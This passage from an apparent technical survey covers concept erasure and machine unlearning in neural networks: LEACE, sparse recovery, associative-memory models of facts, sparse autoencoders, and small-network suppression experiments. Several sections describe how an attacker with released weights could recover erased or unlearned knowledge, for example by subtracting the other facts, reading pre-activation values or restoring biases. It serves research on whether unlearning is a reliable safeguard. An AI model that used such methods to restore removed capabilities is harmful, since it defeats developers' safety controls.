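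A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows why the rescaling helps. Let *y*₁ and *z* be independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let *y*₂ = *y*₁ + *z*. An orthogonal projection removes *z* by setting *y*₂ to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces *y*₂ with *y*₁, which removes *z* just as completely with a change of 1. The difference can be large in real models. To erase parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a classifier to beat guessing.

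In the superposition model, meeting this condition can remove a feature completely. If feature *i* is independent of the others and *z* is its strength, then Σ_yz is Var(*x_i*) *a_i*, so LEACE sends *a_i* to zero and no decoder can recover the feature. If the features are correlated, Σ_yz is a weighted sum of several directions, so LEACE deletes that sum instead of *a_i*, and part of *a_i* generally remains even with unlimited data.

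He and colleagues prove a related result for two labels that are associated, such as the tube and the diagnosis. After an edit that equalises the mean representations of patients with and without the tube, any linear score still informative about the diagnosis must also carry some information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In their experiment, attackers who knew the diagnosis could still rank patients by how likely they were to have a tube after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE also lowered the AUROC of linear detectors for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731.

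The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, the class means differ slightly. He and colleagues show that when the signal is strong, the squared difference in the rescaled coordinates grows in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fitting examples.

### A feature that linear estimates miss

Let *z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let *s* be an independent random sign, and let a one-dimensional activation be

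$$h = s\,z$$

The mean of *h* is zero whether *z* is 0 or 1, so LEACE has nothing to erase and leaves *h* unchanged. A linear estimate *wh* + *b* of *z* has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(wh + b - z)^2\right] = \frac{w^2}{2} + \left(b - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \frac14$$

which is smallest at *w* = 0, where the estimate ignores *h* and always returns ½. Yet |*h*| equals *z* every time. In the language of sparse signals, *h* is a feature that can be positive or negative, and *z* records whether it is active. A decoder that recovers the signed strength has also recovered *z*.

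Adding a threshold to the linear decoder lets it partly recover *z*. The rule "answer 1 if *h* exceeds ½" is right whenever *z* = 0 and half the time when *z* = 1, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. But *h* fails the stricter definition of Ravfogel and colleagues, under which no linear classifier may be more accurate than guessing the most common label. Training a classifier in the usual way, with a convex loss, would still give *w* = 0 and so would not find this rule.

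A neural network with a single hidden layer can compute |*h*| as ReLU(*h*) + ReLU(−*h*). A network of that size recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from the word embeddings on which linear classifiers had failed. He and colleagues found a similar gap when they passed photographs of celebrities through four image models and then LEACE. On new photographs, linear readers recovered the erased attributes with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that LEACE can leave information about a concept in the covariance of a vision model's activations, and that a reader using the squares and products of those activations recovers it.

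The later layers of an edited model are nonlinear, so a property that a linear classifier cannot detect at one layer may become linearly detectable at a later one. Belrose and colleagues proposed fitting a new eraser at each layer in turn. When they erased part-of-speech information this way from LLaMA 7B, a language model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. They conclude that language models rely heavily on this information.

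Protection against every reader requires *y′* to be statistically independent of *z*, which is much stronger than equal means. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a nonlinear encoder towards this goal. They prove that the encoder keeps everything except the concept if its output is independent of the concept and a decoder can perfectly reconstruct the original from that output and the concept together. Training may not achieve either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all other content. Simai and colleagues point out that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible without this independence. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst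 case, the activations might contain *z* in encrypted form.

Even when a representation is independent of an erased feature, someone who knows something else about the input can still recover that feature. He and colleagues give the example of two independent fair bits, *z* and *w*, with *y′* equal to 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. On its own, *y′* reveals nothing about *z*, but anyone who also knows *w* can work out *z* exactly.

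### The price of sparing a neighbour

Let the unit vectors *a* and *u* be the direction the editor wants to delete and the direction of another feature, with cosine ρ between them. Projecting out *a* turns *u* into *u* − ρ*a*, whose squared length is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.19, so the other feature keeps 44% of its length. The projection can also create new overlaps. If two perpendicular features each have a cosine of 0.6 with *a*, their cosine with each other after the edit is −0.56.

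The editor could instead require *P* to delete *a* and leave *u* exactly as it was. Samanta and colleagues prove that for |ρ| < 1 such a map exists, but it must lengthen some vector by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

which is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. To see why, write *u* = ρ*a* + √(1 − ρ²) *s*, where *s* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *a*. Since *Pa* = 0, we have *Pu* = √(1 − ρ²) *Ps*. For this to equal *u*, which has length 1, *Ps* must have length 1/√(1 − ρ²).

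One map that attains the bound is

$$P = I - a\,b^{\mathsf T}, \qquad b = \frac{a - \rho u}{1-\rho^2}$$

The vector *b* satisfies *b* · *a* = 1 and *b* · *u* = 0, so it is a linear decoder that reads the unwanted feature without interference from its neighbour. Garg and colleagues give an example with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy", where each feature's decoder vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The map *P* reads the unwanted feature's strength with *b* and subtracts that much of *a*. As the two features' directions get closer, *b* gets longer and the reading gets noisier.

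LEACE also generally lengthens some vectors. When it was applied at every layer, Belrose and colleagues saw the activations in some models grow until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing in enough of an orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from rising.

When |ρ| = 1, *u* and *a* lie on the same line, and no linear map can delete one and keep the other. In small networks with two features in opposite directions, Samanta and colleagues found that erasing one with either LEACE or orthogonal removal more than doubled the error on the other. A nonlinear edit can do better. In the earlier example, where two features share one dimension as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, replacing *h* with max(*h*, 0) hides *f*₂ almost completely and preserves *f*₁ unless both features are on.

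When there are more features than dimensions, a linear map *P* usually cannot delete a feature direction *a* and leave all the others unchanged. The direction *a* is typically a linear combination of the others, *a* = Σ *c_j a_j*, so if *P* leaves them unchanged, then *Pa* = Σ *c_j a_j* = *a*. In the triangle of three directions at 120°, a linear map can delete *a*₁ and spare one neighbour while lengthening vectors by a factor of at most 1.15. No linear map can delete *a*₁ and spare both neighbours, because *a*₁ = −(*a*₂ + *a*₃).

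An editor may accept some damage to the neighbour or some trace of the target. Suppose *P* moves *u* by at most δ, leaves at most a length ε of *a*, and lengthens no vector by more than a factor *K*. Samanta and colleagues show that

$$\delta + |\rho|\,\varepsilon \ge 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

At ρ = 0.9 and *K* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.56, so deleting the target completely moves the neighbour by at least 0.56. An editor who protects the neighbour has to leave part of the target behind, where a reader may find it.

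### Conditions for survival and for loss

Donoho and Elad's uniqueness theorem can be adapted to a single feature. Suppose there is no noise, *PA* is known, and at most *k* features are active. Then a decoder can recover *x_i* from every such signal if and only if *Pa_i* is not a linear combination of 2*k* − 1 or fewer of the other edited columns. The proof is the same as for whole signals, but involves only the null-space vectors of *PA* whose *i*-th entry is nonzero.

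Many edits preserve this condition. If *d* = 1,000, *k* = 10 and the editor deletes 100 estimated directions, the edited columns lie in 900 dimensions. If the original directions and the estimates have no special alignment, any 900 edited columns are linearly independent, while the condition requires only that any 20 be independent. Every feature, including the target, is therefore still uniquely determined. To find the target efficiently by ℓ1 minimisation, the reader also needs *PA* to satisfy a further condition, such as the restricted isometry property.

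With noise, whether feature *i* survives depends on γ, the smallest value of ‖*PAh*‖ among vectors *h* with *h_i* = 1 and at most 2*k* nonzero entries. If the noise is always shorter than γ/2, a reader can tell whether the feature is off or on at strength 1, because a signal with the feature and a signal without it can never produce the same *y′*. If the noise can be γ/2 or longer, some pair of such signals can produce the same *y′*, by the halfway-point argument of the previous section. Setting all the other entries of *h* to zero shows that γ is at most ‖*Pa_i*‖. For the estimate with cosine 0.95, noise of length 0.16 can therefore hide the feature, and shorter noise may be enough if the other edited columns can nearly reproduce *Pa_i*.

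A linear edit *P* truly removes feature *i* if *Pa_i* = 0 and *x_i* is independent of everything else available to the reader. The mutual information between *x_i* and *y′* is then zero. By the data processing inequality, no computation on *y′* can add information about *x_i*, so the feature is also lost to every later layer whose only input is *y′*. In a language model, later layers also use activations at other positions in the text, so the editor has to erase the feature there as well. The layers before the edit still compute feature *i*, so anyone who has their weights can remove *P* and read the original activations.

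## How far does sparse recovery apply to knowledge stored in weights?

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights instead of filtering its activations. The recovery theorems assume a known dictionary and the activations for a single input, on which only a few features are active. Weights have no known dictionary. They also store every fact the model has learned, whatever the prompt, so a list of those facts' strengths is not sparse.

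No published theorem appears to apply sparse recovery to the weights of an unlearned language model. The nearest results serve other purposes. *Compressed-Sensing-Guided, Inference-Aware Structured Reduction for Large Language Models* (2026) proves stable recovery under the restricted isometry property, but uses it to shrink a model. *Gibbs randomness-compression proposition* (2025) applies compressed sensing to learned weights that are already known, in order to compress them. *Compressive Sensing* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026) links the field to deep learning through networks built from recovery algorithms and the tendency of gradient descent to find sparse solutions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) offers a theory of unlearning, in which the coherence between the forgotten and retained data explains how far forgetting damages retained knowledge, but it does not deal with recovery.

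### A store of keys and values

A simple model of factual recall shows what such a theorem would have to handle. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Each fact *i* has a key *k_i* for its subject and a value *v_i* for its answer. (With a subscript, *k_i* is a vector and has nothing to do with the sparsity *k*.) The memory is

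$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,k_i^{\mathsf T}$$

To recall the answer for subject *j*, multiply *W* by *k_j* and pick the candidate value that has the largest inner product with the result. If all vectors have length 1, the right answer scores

$$v_j \cdot W k_j = 1 + \sum_{i\neq j} (v_j\cdot v_i)(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

The sum on the right is cross-talk from the other facts. Keys at right angles would eliminate it, but then a *d* × *d* matrix could hold only *d* facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random directions, the number of facts can grow in proportion to the number of weights, *d*², up to logarithmic factors. When they trained such memories, the number of facts recalled with at least 99% accuracy grew at the predicted rate.

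Let *d* = 1,000 and *N* = 10,000, with random keys and values. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√*d*, so each product in the sum is about 1/*d*. The signs are random, so the total cross-talk is about √*N*/*d* = 0.1. The highest-scoring wrong answer typically reaches about 0.4, and the right answer scores near 1, so it ranks first practically every time.

Suppose unlearning shrinks fact *j* to a strength *s*, leaving *s v_j k_j*ᵀ in the matrix. At *s* = 0.5, the right answer scores five times the cross-talk and ranks first among 10,000 candidates about four times in five. At *s* = 0.05, it scores half the cross-talk and more than a third of the wrong answers beat it, so a test based only on the memory's answers would find that the fact is gone.

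An auditor who knows all the keys and values can still find the trace, without relying on sparsity. Each entry of *W* gives a linear equation in the strengths, so the auditor has a million equations for 10,000 unknowns. The matrices *v_i k_i*ᵀ are nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of about 1/1,000, so the solution is unique and stable. With exact weights, least squares returns the trace's strength of 0.05. Rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, as in 4-bit storage, adds an error of about 0.015 to each strength, so the trace is still about three times as large as the error.

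The auditor already knows the fact, however, so the calculation detects knowledge but doesn't recover it. An attacker might know the keys and the possible answers, but not which answer belongs to which subject. This attacker can recall the other 9,999 facts in the ordinary way, fit their strengths, and subtract them from *W*. The remainder is close to 0.05 *v_j k_j*ᵀ, and multiplying it by *k_j* gives a vector that points at the missing answer, with almost no cross-talk. After 4-bit rounding, the attack usually fails because the best of 10,000 wrong answers then scores about 0.06, though the trace can still be strong enough to confirm a suspected answer.

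The attacker's problem also has a sparse form, because the memory contains only 10,000 of the 100 million possible pairs of subject and answer. With *k* = 10,000 and *m* = 100 million, *k* ln(*m*/*k*) is about 92,000, well below the million available measurements. But this dictionary is far from random. Any 1,001 values in 1,000 dimensions are linearly dependent, so attaching all of them to one key gives a null-space vector with at most 1,001 nonzero entries. By Donoho and Elad's condition, uniqueness can therefore fail for stores of as few as 501 pairs. The stores that collide attach hundreds of answers to a single subject, which cannot happen in a memory with one answer per subject. Since a guarantee for all sparse signals is out of reach here, a theorem about weights would need to use the restriction to one answer per subject.

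### Exact and inexact subtraction

Subtracting exactly *v_j k_j*ᵀ from the matrix leaves no trace of fact *j*. As with an erased feature, the answer may still follow from the remaining facts. A reader who knows that each of the 10,000 answers belongs to exactly one subject can find the missing answer by elimination.

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tests exact subtraction in a model that keeps facts from its input text in a linear store. To erase a fact, the model recomputes the vectors it wrote for the text containing that fact and subtracts them from the store. Recall of the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while recall of the four other facts was 84.1%. Recall from the store alone was 3.5%, so the drop was not because later processing overrode an answer still in the store. On texts four times as long as those used in training, recall of the erased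 fact fell from 81.0% to 3.1%.

Developers of a trained language model cannot copy this procedure, because they do not know exactly what training stored in the weights. Suppose they know the value *v_j* but have only an estimate *k̂* of the key *k_j*, and the cosine between the two keys is 0.95. Subtracting *v_j k̂*ᵀ leaves *v_j*(*k_j* − *k̂*)ᵀ. The strength measured by ordinary recall is then 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, the undetectable case above. But the leftover matrix has a total size of √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32, more than six times the recall strength. An attacker who has the exact weights and has subtracted the other facts can read *v_j* directly from the columns of this matrix.

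### Where a language model departs from the example

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the same formula to real language models. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, and the value is the output direction of the answer. Someone with the weights can estimate the keys by running prompts through the model and the values by reading its output layer. But *W* is an "effective operator" that summarises how the whole network turns subjects into answers. No matrix in the model's files has to equal *W*, so someone with the weights can't just write down a million equations and solve them.

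Real keys are not random either. In one experiment, researchers taught a model 10,000 invented places and their countries, using four kinds of name that ranged from random identifiers to blends of real place names, such as "Bergadena". Before training, the identifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to real cities, and learning them lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by 2.1 percentage points. The figures were 0.58 and 3.8 points for one intermediate kind, 0.64 and 7.2 points for the other, and 0.71 and 10.3 points for the blends. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points with the blends and by at most 4 with the identifiers. In the associative memory, a write to one key changes the output for another in proportion to their overlap, which predicts this order but not the size of the losses.

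Entities can overlap without being related in meaning. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found seemingly unrelated entities with cosine similarities of at least 0.9 in some layer after rescaling. Unlearning such entities lowered scores on other entities, which nobody had asked to remove, by an average of 0.331, compared with 0.052 for randomly chosen requests.

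The capacity theorem for the linear memory also assumes that no two subjects share an answer. Without that assumption, capacity may fall to about *d* facts. If the 10,000 subjects in the example shared 100 birth cities, cross-talk would rise from 0.1 to about 0.33, because 100 keys would contribute to each city's score. An auditor with all the keys and values could still solve for the strengths.

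A fact may also have more than one possible location. Nichani and colleagues prove that a small transformer can store facts either in its attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, or in its MLP, which then processes each position separately. An editor who changes only one of them may miss facts stored in the other. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger models use fewer parameters for each piece of knowledge, which could make facts easier to locate. However, the theorems need a different kind of sparsity, because each fact may occupy few weights while the model contains millions of facts.

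Finally, unlearning rarely just multiplies one strength by a constant. Methods such as RMU change the representation of the subject, which moves the keys. Anyone trying to recover the knowledge must then find a new dictionary before solving for the strengths.

### When the dictionary is unknown

The matrix *W* alone does not determine the dictionary, because any matrix can be written as a sum of products *v k*ᵀ in infinitely many ways, and nothing in *W* shows which one corresponds to facts. Activations are more informative because a researcher can collect them for many inputs.

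Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when activations *y* = *Ax* determine both the dictionary *A* and the feature values *x*. If *A* satisfies the uniqueness condition for *k*-sparse signals and the samples are varied enough, the data have only one *k*-sparse explanation, apart from the order and scale of the features. This is because all samples with the same *k* active features lie in one *k*-dimensional subspace, and two such subspaces that share a single feature meet only along that feature's line. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data.

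Sparse recovery leaves each feature's scale undetermined, but this does not prevent it from finding a suppressed feature. A feature that unlearning has shrunk to a twentieth of its strength still lies along the same line, so without noise it is just as easy to find. The amount of data needed is a more serious difficulty. One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees requires *k* + 1 random samples for every possible set of *k* features, which is about 3 × 10³⁴ samples for *m* = 10,000 features and *k* = 10. That many samples are sufficient but not necessary, and practical methods work with far fewer, though without this guarantee.

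Learning the features of a network also assumes that its activations depend linearly on them. Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive this linearity for an idealised classifier in *Complete or Sparse*. Hidden variables generate the inputs through an unknown nonlinear function, and the correct labels depend on *r* independent linear combinations of those variables. If the layer has at least *r* dimensions, the part of its activations that the output layer uses is linear in the variables at every optimum of training. If the variables are also *k*-sparse and the combinations satisfy the uniqueness condition, the activations determine every variable. With fewer than *r* dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so a linear dictionary no longer describes it. In simulations with *r* = 8, a nonlinear encoder fitted the labels better than a linear one at widths of 2, 4 and 6, while both had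 almost no error at 8 and 10.

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) also combines identifiability with compressed sensing and works with activations. Zhou and Klindt's theorem does not constrain any part of the activations that the output layer ignores. This matters for unlearning because, if an edit makes the output stop depending on a feature, the training loss is the same whether the layer has dropped the feature or still carries it.

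### What sparse autoencoders recover

In practice, researchers estimate a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. The autoencoder then uses the learned dictionary to rebuild the vector from the latents. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few nonzero latents.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different dictionaries and different latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, a second encoder using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data just as accurately while activating different latents. They also show that the latents become nearly unique if the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that occur in the data, under further conditions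 such as low reconstruction error and enough variety in which latents occur together. This weaker form of the property is much easier to check than the full one, and the dictionaries they trained satisfied it approximately. Even so, two runs may agree on latents that don't correspond to the features the network uses.

The usual sparse autoencoder encoder is also a weak recovery method, because it applies one linear map and keeps the largest results instead of estimating the latents jointly. Nelson and colleagues identify this as one source of instability. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the true features only under extreme sparsity, when almost every input has at most one active feature.

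Tests with known features give mixed results. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test in which an autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions, although recovery was almost complete with another way of generating and matching the features. In a test on chess, autoencoders covered 0.48 of the target properties, while supervised probes on the same activations covered 0.98. The sparsity penalty can also keep a correct latent inactive. A latent for cities might stay off when the text mentions Paris because a more specific latent for Paris already accounts for the activations. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that unlearning has removed a feature.

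Editing with autoencoders has worked best for removing a misleading cue. In the SHIFT experiment, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, researchers trained a classifier to predict professions from a language model's activations, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and switched off those unrelated to profession (55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B). On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% in the first model and from 18.2% to 50.0% in the second. Switching off the same number of random latents did not help. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the worst-served group's accuracy further, to 89.0% and 92.9%, close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

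These scores measure whether the classifier relies on gender, not whether a new probe could still find gender in the activations. The edit also acts only while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can leave it out.

In image generators, autoencoder edits have done more damage. Shi and colleagues report that suppressing a concept by multiplying its latents by a negative number left visible flaws in 43% to 61% of images, compared with 1% to 2% for the unedited models. Gentler edits did not fully remove the concept.

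### Facts as computations

Sparse recovery applies to features that an activation vector already represents. Recalling a fact is a computation that takes a subject and produces an answer, and computing features can require far more neurons than representing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) show that a layer can represent *m* sparse features with as few as order log *m* neurons. For a broad class of tasks, computing *m* new features takes at least order √(*m* log *m*) neurons and *m* log *m* parameters, so *d* neurons can compute at most order *d*²/log *d* features for these tasks.

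The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose one architecture must be able to represent any one-to-one matching of *m* subjects to *m* answers, depending on its weights. There are *m*! possible matchings, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(*m*!) bits. For *m* = 10,000 this is about 118,000 bits. Adler and Shavit prove that a bound of the same order holds even if the network may make some mistakes. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family, and a network built for one particular task may be much smaller.

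After unlearning, a layer may still represent the subject and be able to represent every possible answer, even though no weights connect the subject to the correct one. A perfect decoder of that layer would recover the subject's features, but it could recover the answer only if an earlier layer had already computed it. Conversely, the weights may still contain the connection but the edited model may never activate it, so activations on ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

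### How much the weights can hold

To measure storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies and calculated how many bits a model must contain to answer as accurately as it did. Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those that had seen it 100 times stored about 1. Reducing the weights to 8 bits did not lower capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised their estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83.

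The matrix in the example stores far less, 0.13 bits per weight, because it holds 10,000 facts and choosing one of 10,000 answers takes 13.3 bits. At 2 bits per weight it would have to hold about 119,000 facts. Cross-talk would then be about 0.34, and a wrong answer would usually score higher than the right one. Trained networks must therefore store facts more efficiently than a plain sum of random pairs does. Even at 2 bits per weight, an auditor with all the keys and values would have eight equations for every unknown.

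Estimates of this kind could help distinguish recovery from new learning only if they were upper bounds. Someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model often trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights. If the adapter were too small to contain the recovered facts, they must have come from the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes its capacity estimates, such as 2.00 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, as lower bounds, which cannot show that an adapter is too small.

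Limited capacity does not push forgotten facts out of a model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Ten thousand forgotten facts at 13.3 bits each would take up about one hundred-thousandth of that, so the model could keep them all with no noticeable loss of room for the knowledge it retains.

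## What happens to a suppressed feature in networks small enough to trace?

In a small network trained on synthetic data, researchers can know the full dictionary of features and list everything the network has stored, which nobody can do for a large language model. They can therefore follow one feature through unlearning and measure what is left of it.

### One silent output

Samanta and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, to fit 16 features into 4 dimensions. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network computes

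$$y = Ax, \qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(Uy + b)$$

The encoder *A* is the dictionary, so the direction of every feature is known exactly. The decoder consists of the matrix *U* and the biases *b*, which add a constant to each output before the ReLU.

Once a network could reconstruct its inputs, Samanta and colleagues chose one feature as the target and trained for another 5,000 steps with an added penalty on the square of the target's output. Training pushed that output to zero on almost every input, even though the loss would have been lowest if the output were only scaled down, which would have left detection intact.

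The encoder stays frozen throughout the main experiment. The target and a partner feature have opposite directions of length 0.2. No linear edit could therefore delete one and keep the other, but a ReLU decoder can suppress the target alone. Samanta and colleagues trained 100 such networks from different random seeds.

After suppression, the target's output distinguished inputs with the target from inputs without it no better than chance (AUROC 0.505). Samanta and colleagues then restored a single number, the target's bias, to a value saved before suppression, which raised the AUROC to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing the target. It still estimated the target's strength poorly. Its mean squared error on inputs containing the target fell from 0.397 to 0.223, but a matched group of 30 networks had an error of 0.141 before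 suppression.

To see why one number matters so much, let *q* be the inner product of the target's direction with its row of *U*. When the target is present alone at strength *s*, its output before the ReLU is

$$z = qs + b$$

In all 100 networks, *q* was still positive after suppression, so a stronger target still raised *z*. But the bias *b* was so low that *z* almost never rose above zero, so the ReLU gave nearly all inputs the same output, zero. Raising *b* brings the higher values of *z* above zero again but cannot change how the inputs rank, so interference from other features limits the recovery. With the restored bias, the AUROC for telling the target alone from its partner alone was 0.946, and it was 0.840 when unrelated features were also present.

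Because the encoder was frozen, the activations necessarily carried the target as well as before. The experiment shows where in the decoder the loss occurred. In the matched group, restoring only the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820, restoring only the target's row of *U* gave 0.557, and restoring both returned it to the original 0.853. The result does not depend on the two features pointing in opposite directions. At 14 other angles between them, down to a right angle, restoring only the bias gave between 0.810 and 0.817.

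Changes to the architecture made more difference. Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that lets small negative values through. Suppression then cut the typical size of the target's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output's AUROC for detecting the target barely moved, from 0.853 to 0.851. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring the output weights as well gave 0.688, still below the original because the extra layer had also changed.

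### An output that rises for the wrong inputs

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU on the target's output with the absolute value, which makes hidden negative scores visible. Suppose *q* = 0.5 and suppression has lowered the bias to −0.8. The partner points the opposite way, so it lowers *z* by as much as the target raises it. At strength 1, the possible outputs are:

| Input | *z* after suppression | With ReLU | With absolute value | With ReLU and bias restored to −0.1 |
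|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Partner alone | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The absolute value does raise the output when the target is present, but it raises it more when the target is absent.

The trained networks behaved the same way. On inputs containing the target, the absolute value reduced the error to 0.229, almost as low as restoring the bias did, so this would have looked like a recovery to anyone who tested only those inputs. On inputs without the target, the error rose from zero to 0.912, and an empty input produced an average output of 0.766. In all 100 networks, the partner alone scored higher than the target alone at the same strength.

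On ordinary mixed inputs the AUROC was 0.159, far enough below 0.5 to be informative. When *z* is negative, its absolute value is −*z*, so the patched output ranks the inputs in reverse order. Reversing that ranking gives an AUROC of 0.841.

Restoring the bias requires a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved before suppression. An attacker who downloads only the unlearned weights normally has no such copy, and Samanta and colleagues do not present their patch as a general attack. But reading *z* before the ReLU requires only the downloaded weights, and the reversed ranking implies that it would detect the target about as well.

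A small transformer also showed an uninformative increase. Raising the bias of a suppressed token always raises that token's probability, whatever the input. When Samanta and colleagues did this, the average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035, which they do not count as evidence of recovery.

### When the encoder can change

Results were very different when the encoder trained along with the decoder during suppression. At equal learning rates, the target's column in *A* shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe's score on the activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

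To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks that had been suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and continued training in three ways. They then tested the activations with a linear probe and with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can respond to narrow ranges of values. The last column repeats the tree test with Gaussian noise added to the activations, at 10% of their typical size before suppression.

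| Continued training | Length of target's column | Linear probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, target present in inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, target set to zero in inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Target's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

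Training the other outputs gradually erased the target's column, even without the penalty on the target's own output, as long as the target still appeared in the inputs.

A theorem in the same paper explains why. Let *v* be the target's column, and let ξ be the target's strength minus its average, with variance σ². List the other features in *r*, and suppose the network reconstructs them as

$$\hat r = f(r) + C(r)\,v\,\xi$$

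Here *f*(*r*) is the reconstruction when the target is at its average strength, and *C*(*r*) describes how the decoder passes a disturbance in the activations on to the other outputs. If ξ is independent of *r*, the average loss on those outputs is

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^{\mathsf T} H v, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\left[C(r)^{\mathsf T} C(r)\right]$$

with *n* = 16. The proof expands the squared error. One term is the error without the disturbance, one is the square of the disturbance, and the cross term is proportional to ξ. Since ξ averages zero whatever the other features are, the cross term vanishes. The extra cost that remains is never negative. An independent feature tells the decoder nothing about the others, so any trace of it in their outputs can only do harm.

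Gradient descent in very small steps then shrinks *v* exponentially in every direction that affects the other outputs, and leaves it unchanged in directions that do not. Exponential decay never reaches zero, which is consistent with the short column that remained. The theorem assumes that *f* and *C* stay fixed while *v* changes, and that the target does not affect which ReLUs are active. Real training can violate both assumptions. If the target were correlated with the other features, keeping part of it could also lower the losses on those features.

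When the target was set to zero in the inputs, there was no disturbance to remove and the column received no gradient, so its length stayed at exactly 0.2. This case more closely resembles unlearning with a retain set that developers have cleared of the unwanted subject, because training on such data creates no pressure to weaken a feature that never appears.

Sparse inputs probably explain part of the tree probe's score of 0.718 for a column shrunk to one-eightieth of its original length. None of the other 15 features is present in 21% of cases (0.9¹⁵). In those cases, the activations are exactly zero without the target feature and slightly different from zero with it. A probe that used only these cases and guessed on the rest would achieve an AUROC of about 0.68.

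Compressed sensing implies that a better decoder could recover more. With four dimensions and no special alignment among the columns, almost every signal with fewer than four active features is the only such signal that fits its activations. About 93% of the inputs are that sparse. Without noise, a decoder with the exact dictionary could therefore identify the target in most inputs, however short the target's column.

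The added noise removed this advantage, because shrinking a column by a factor of 80 reduces the noise it can withstand by the same factor. But Samanta and colleagues added the noise as a stress test. An attacker who runs the released weights gets the activations with only rounding error, and can keep looking for a trace that later layers could not use.

### How a two-layer network stores a rule

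The target in these autoencoders is a property of the input. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied rules that a network learns and stores in its weights, which is closer to knowledge in the usual sense. Their networks receive a list of true-or-false variables and decide whether it satisfies a formula such as

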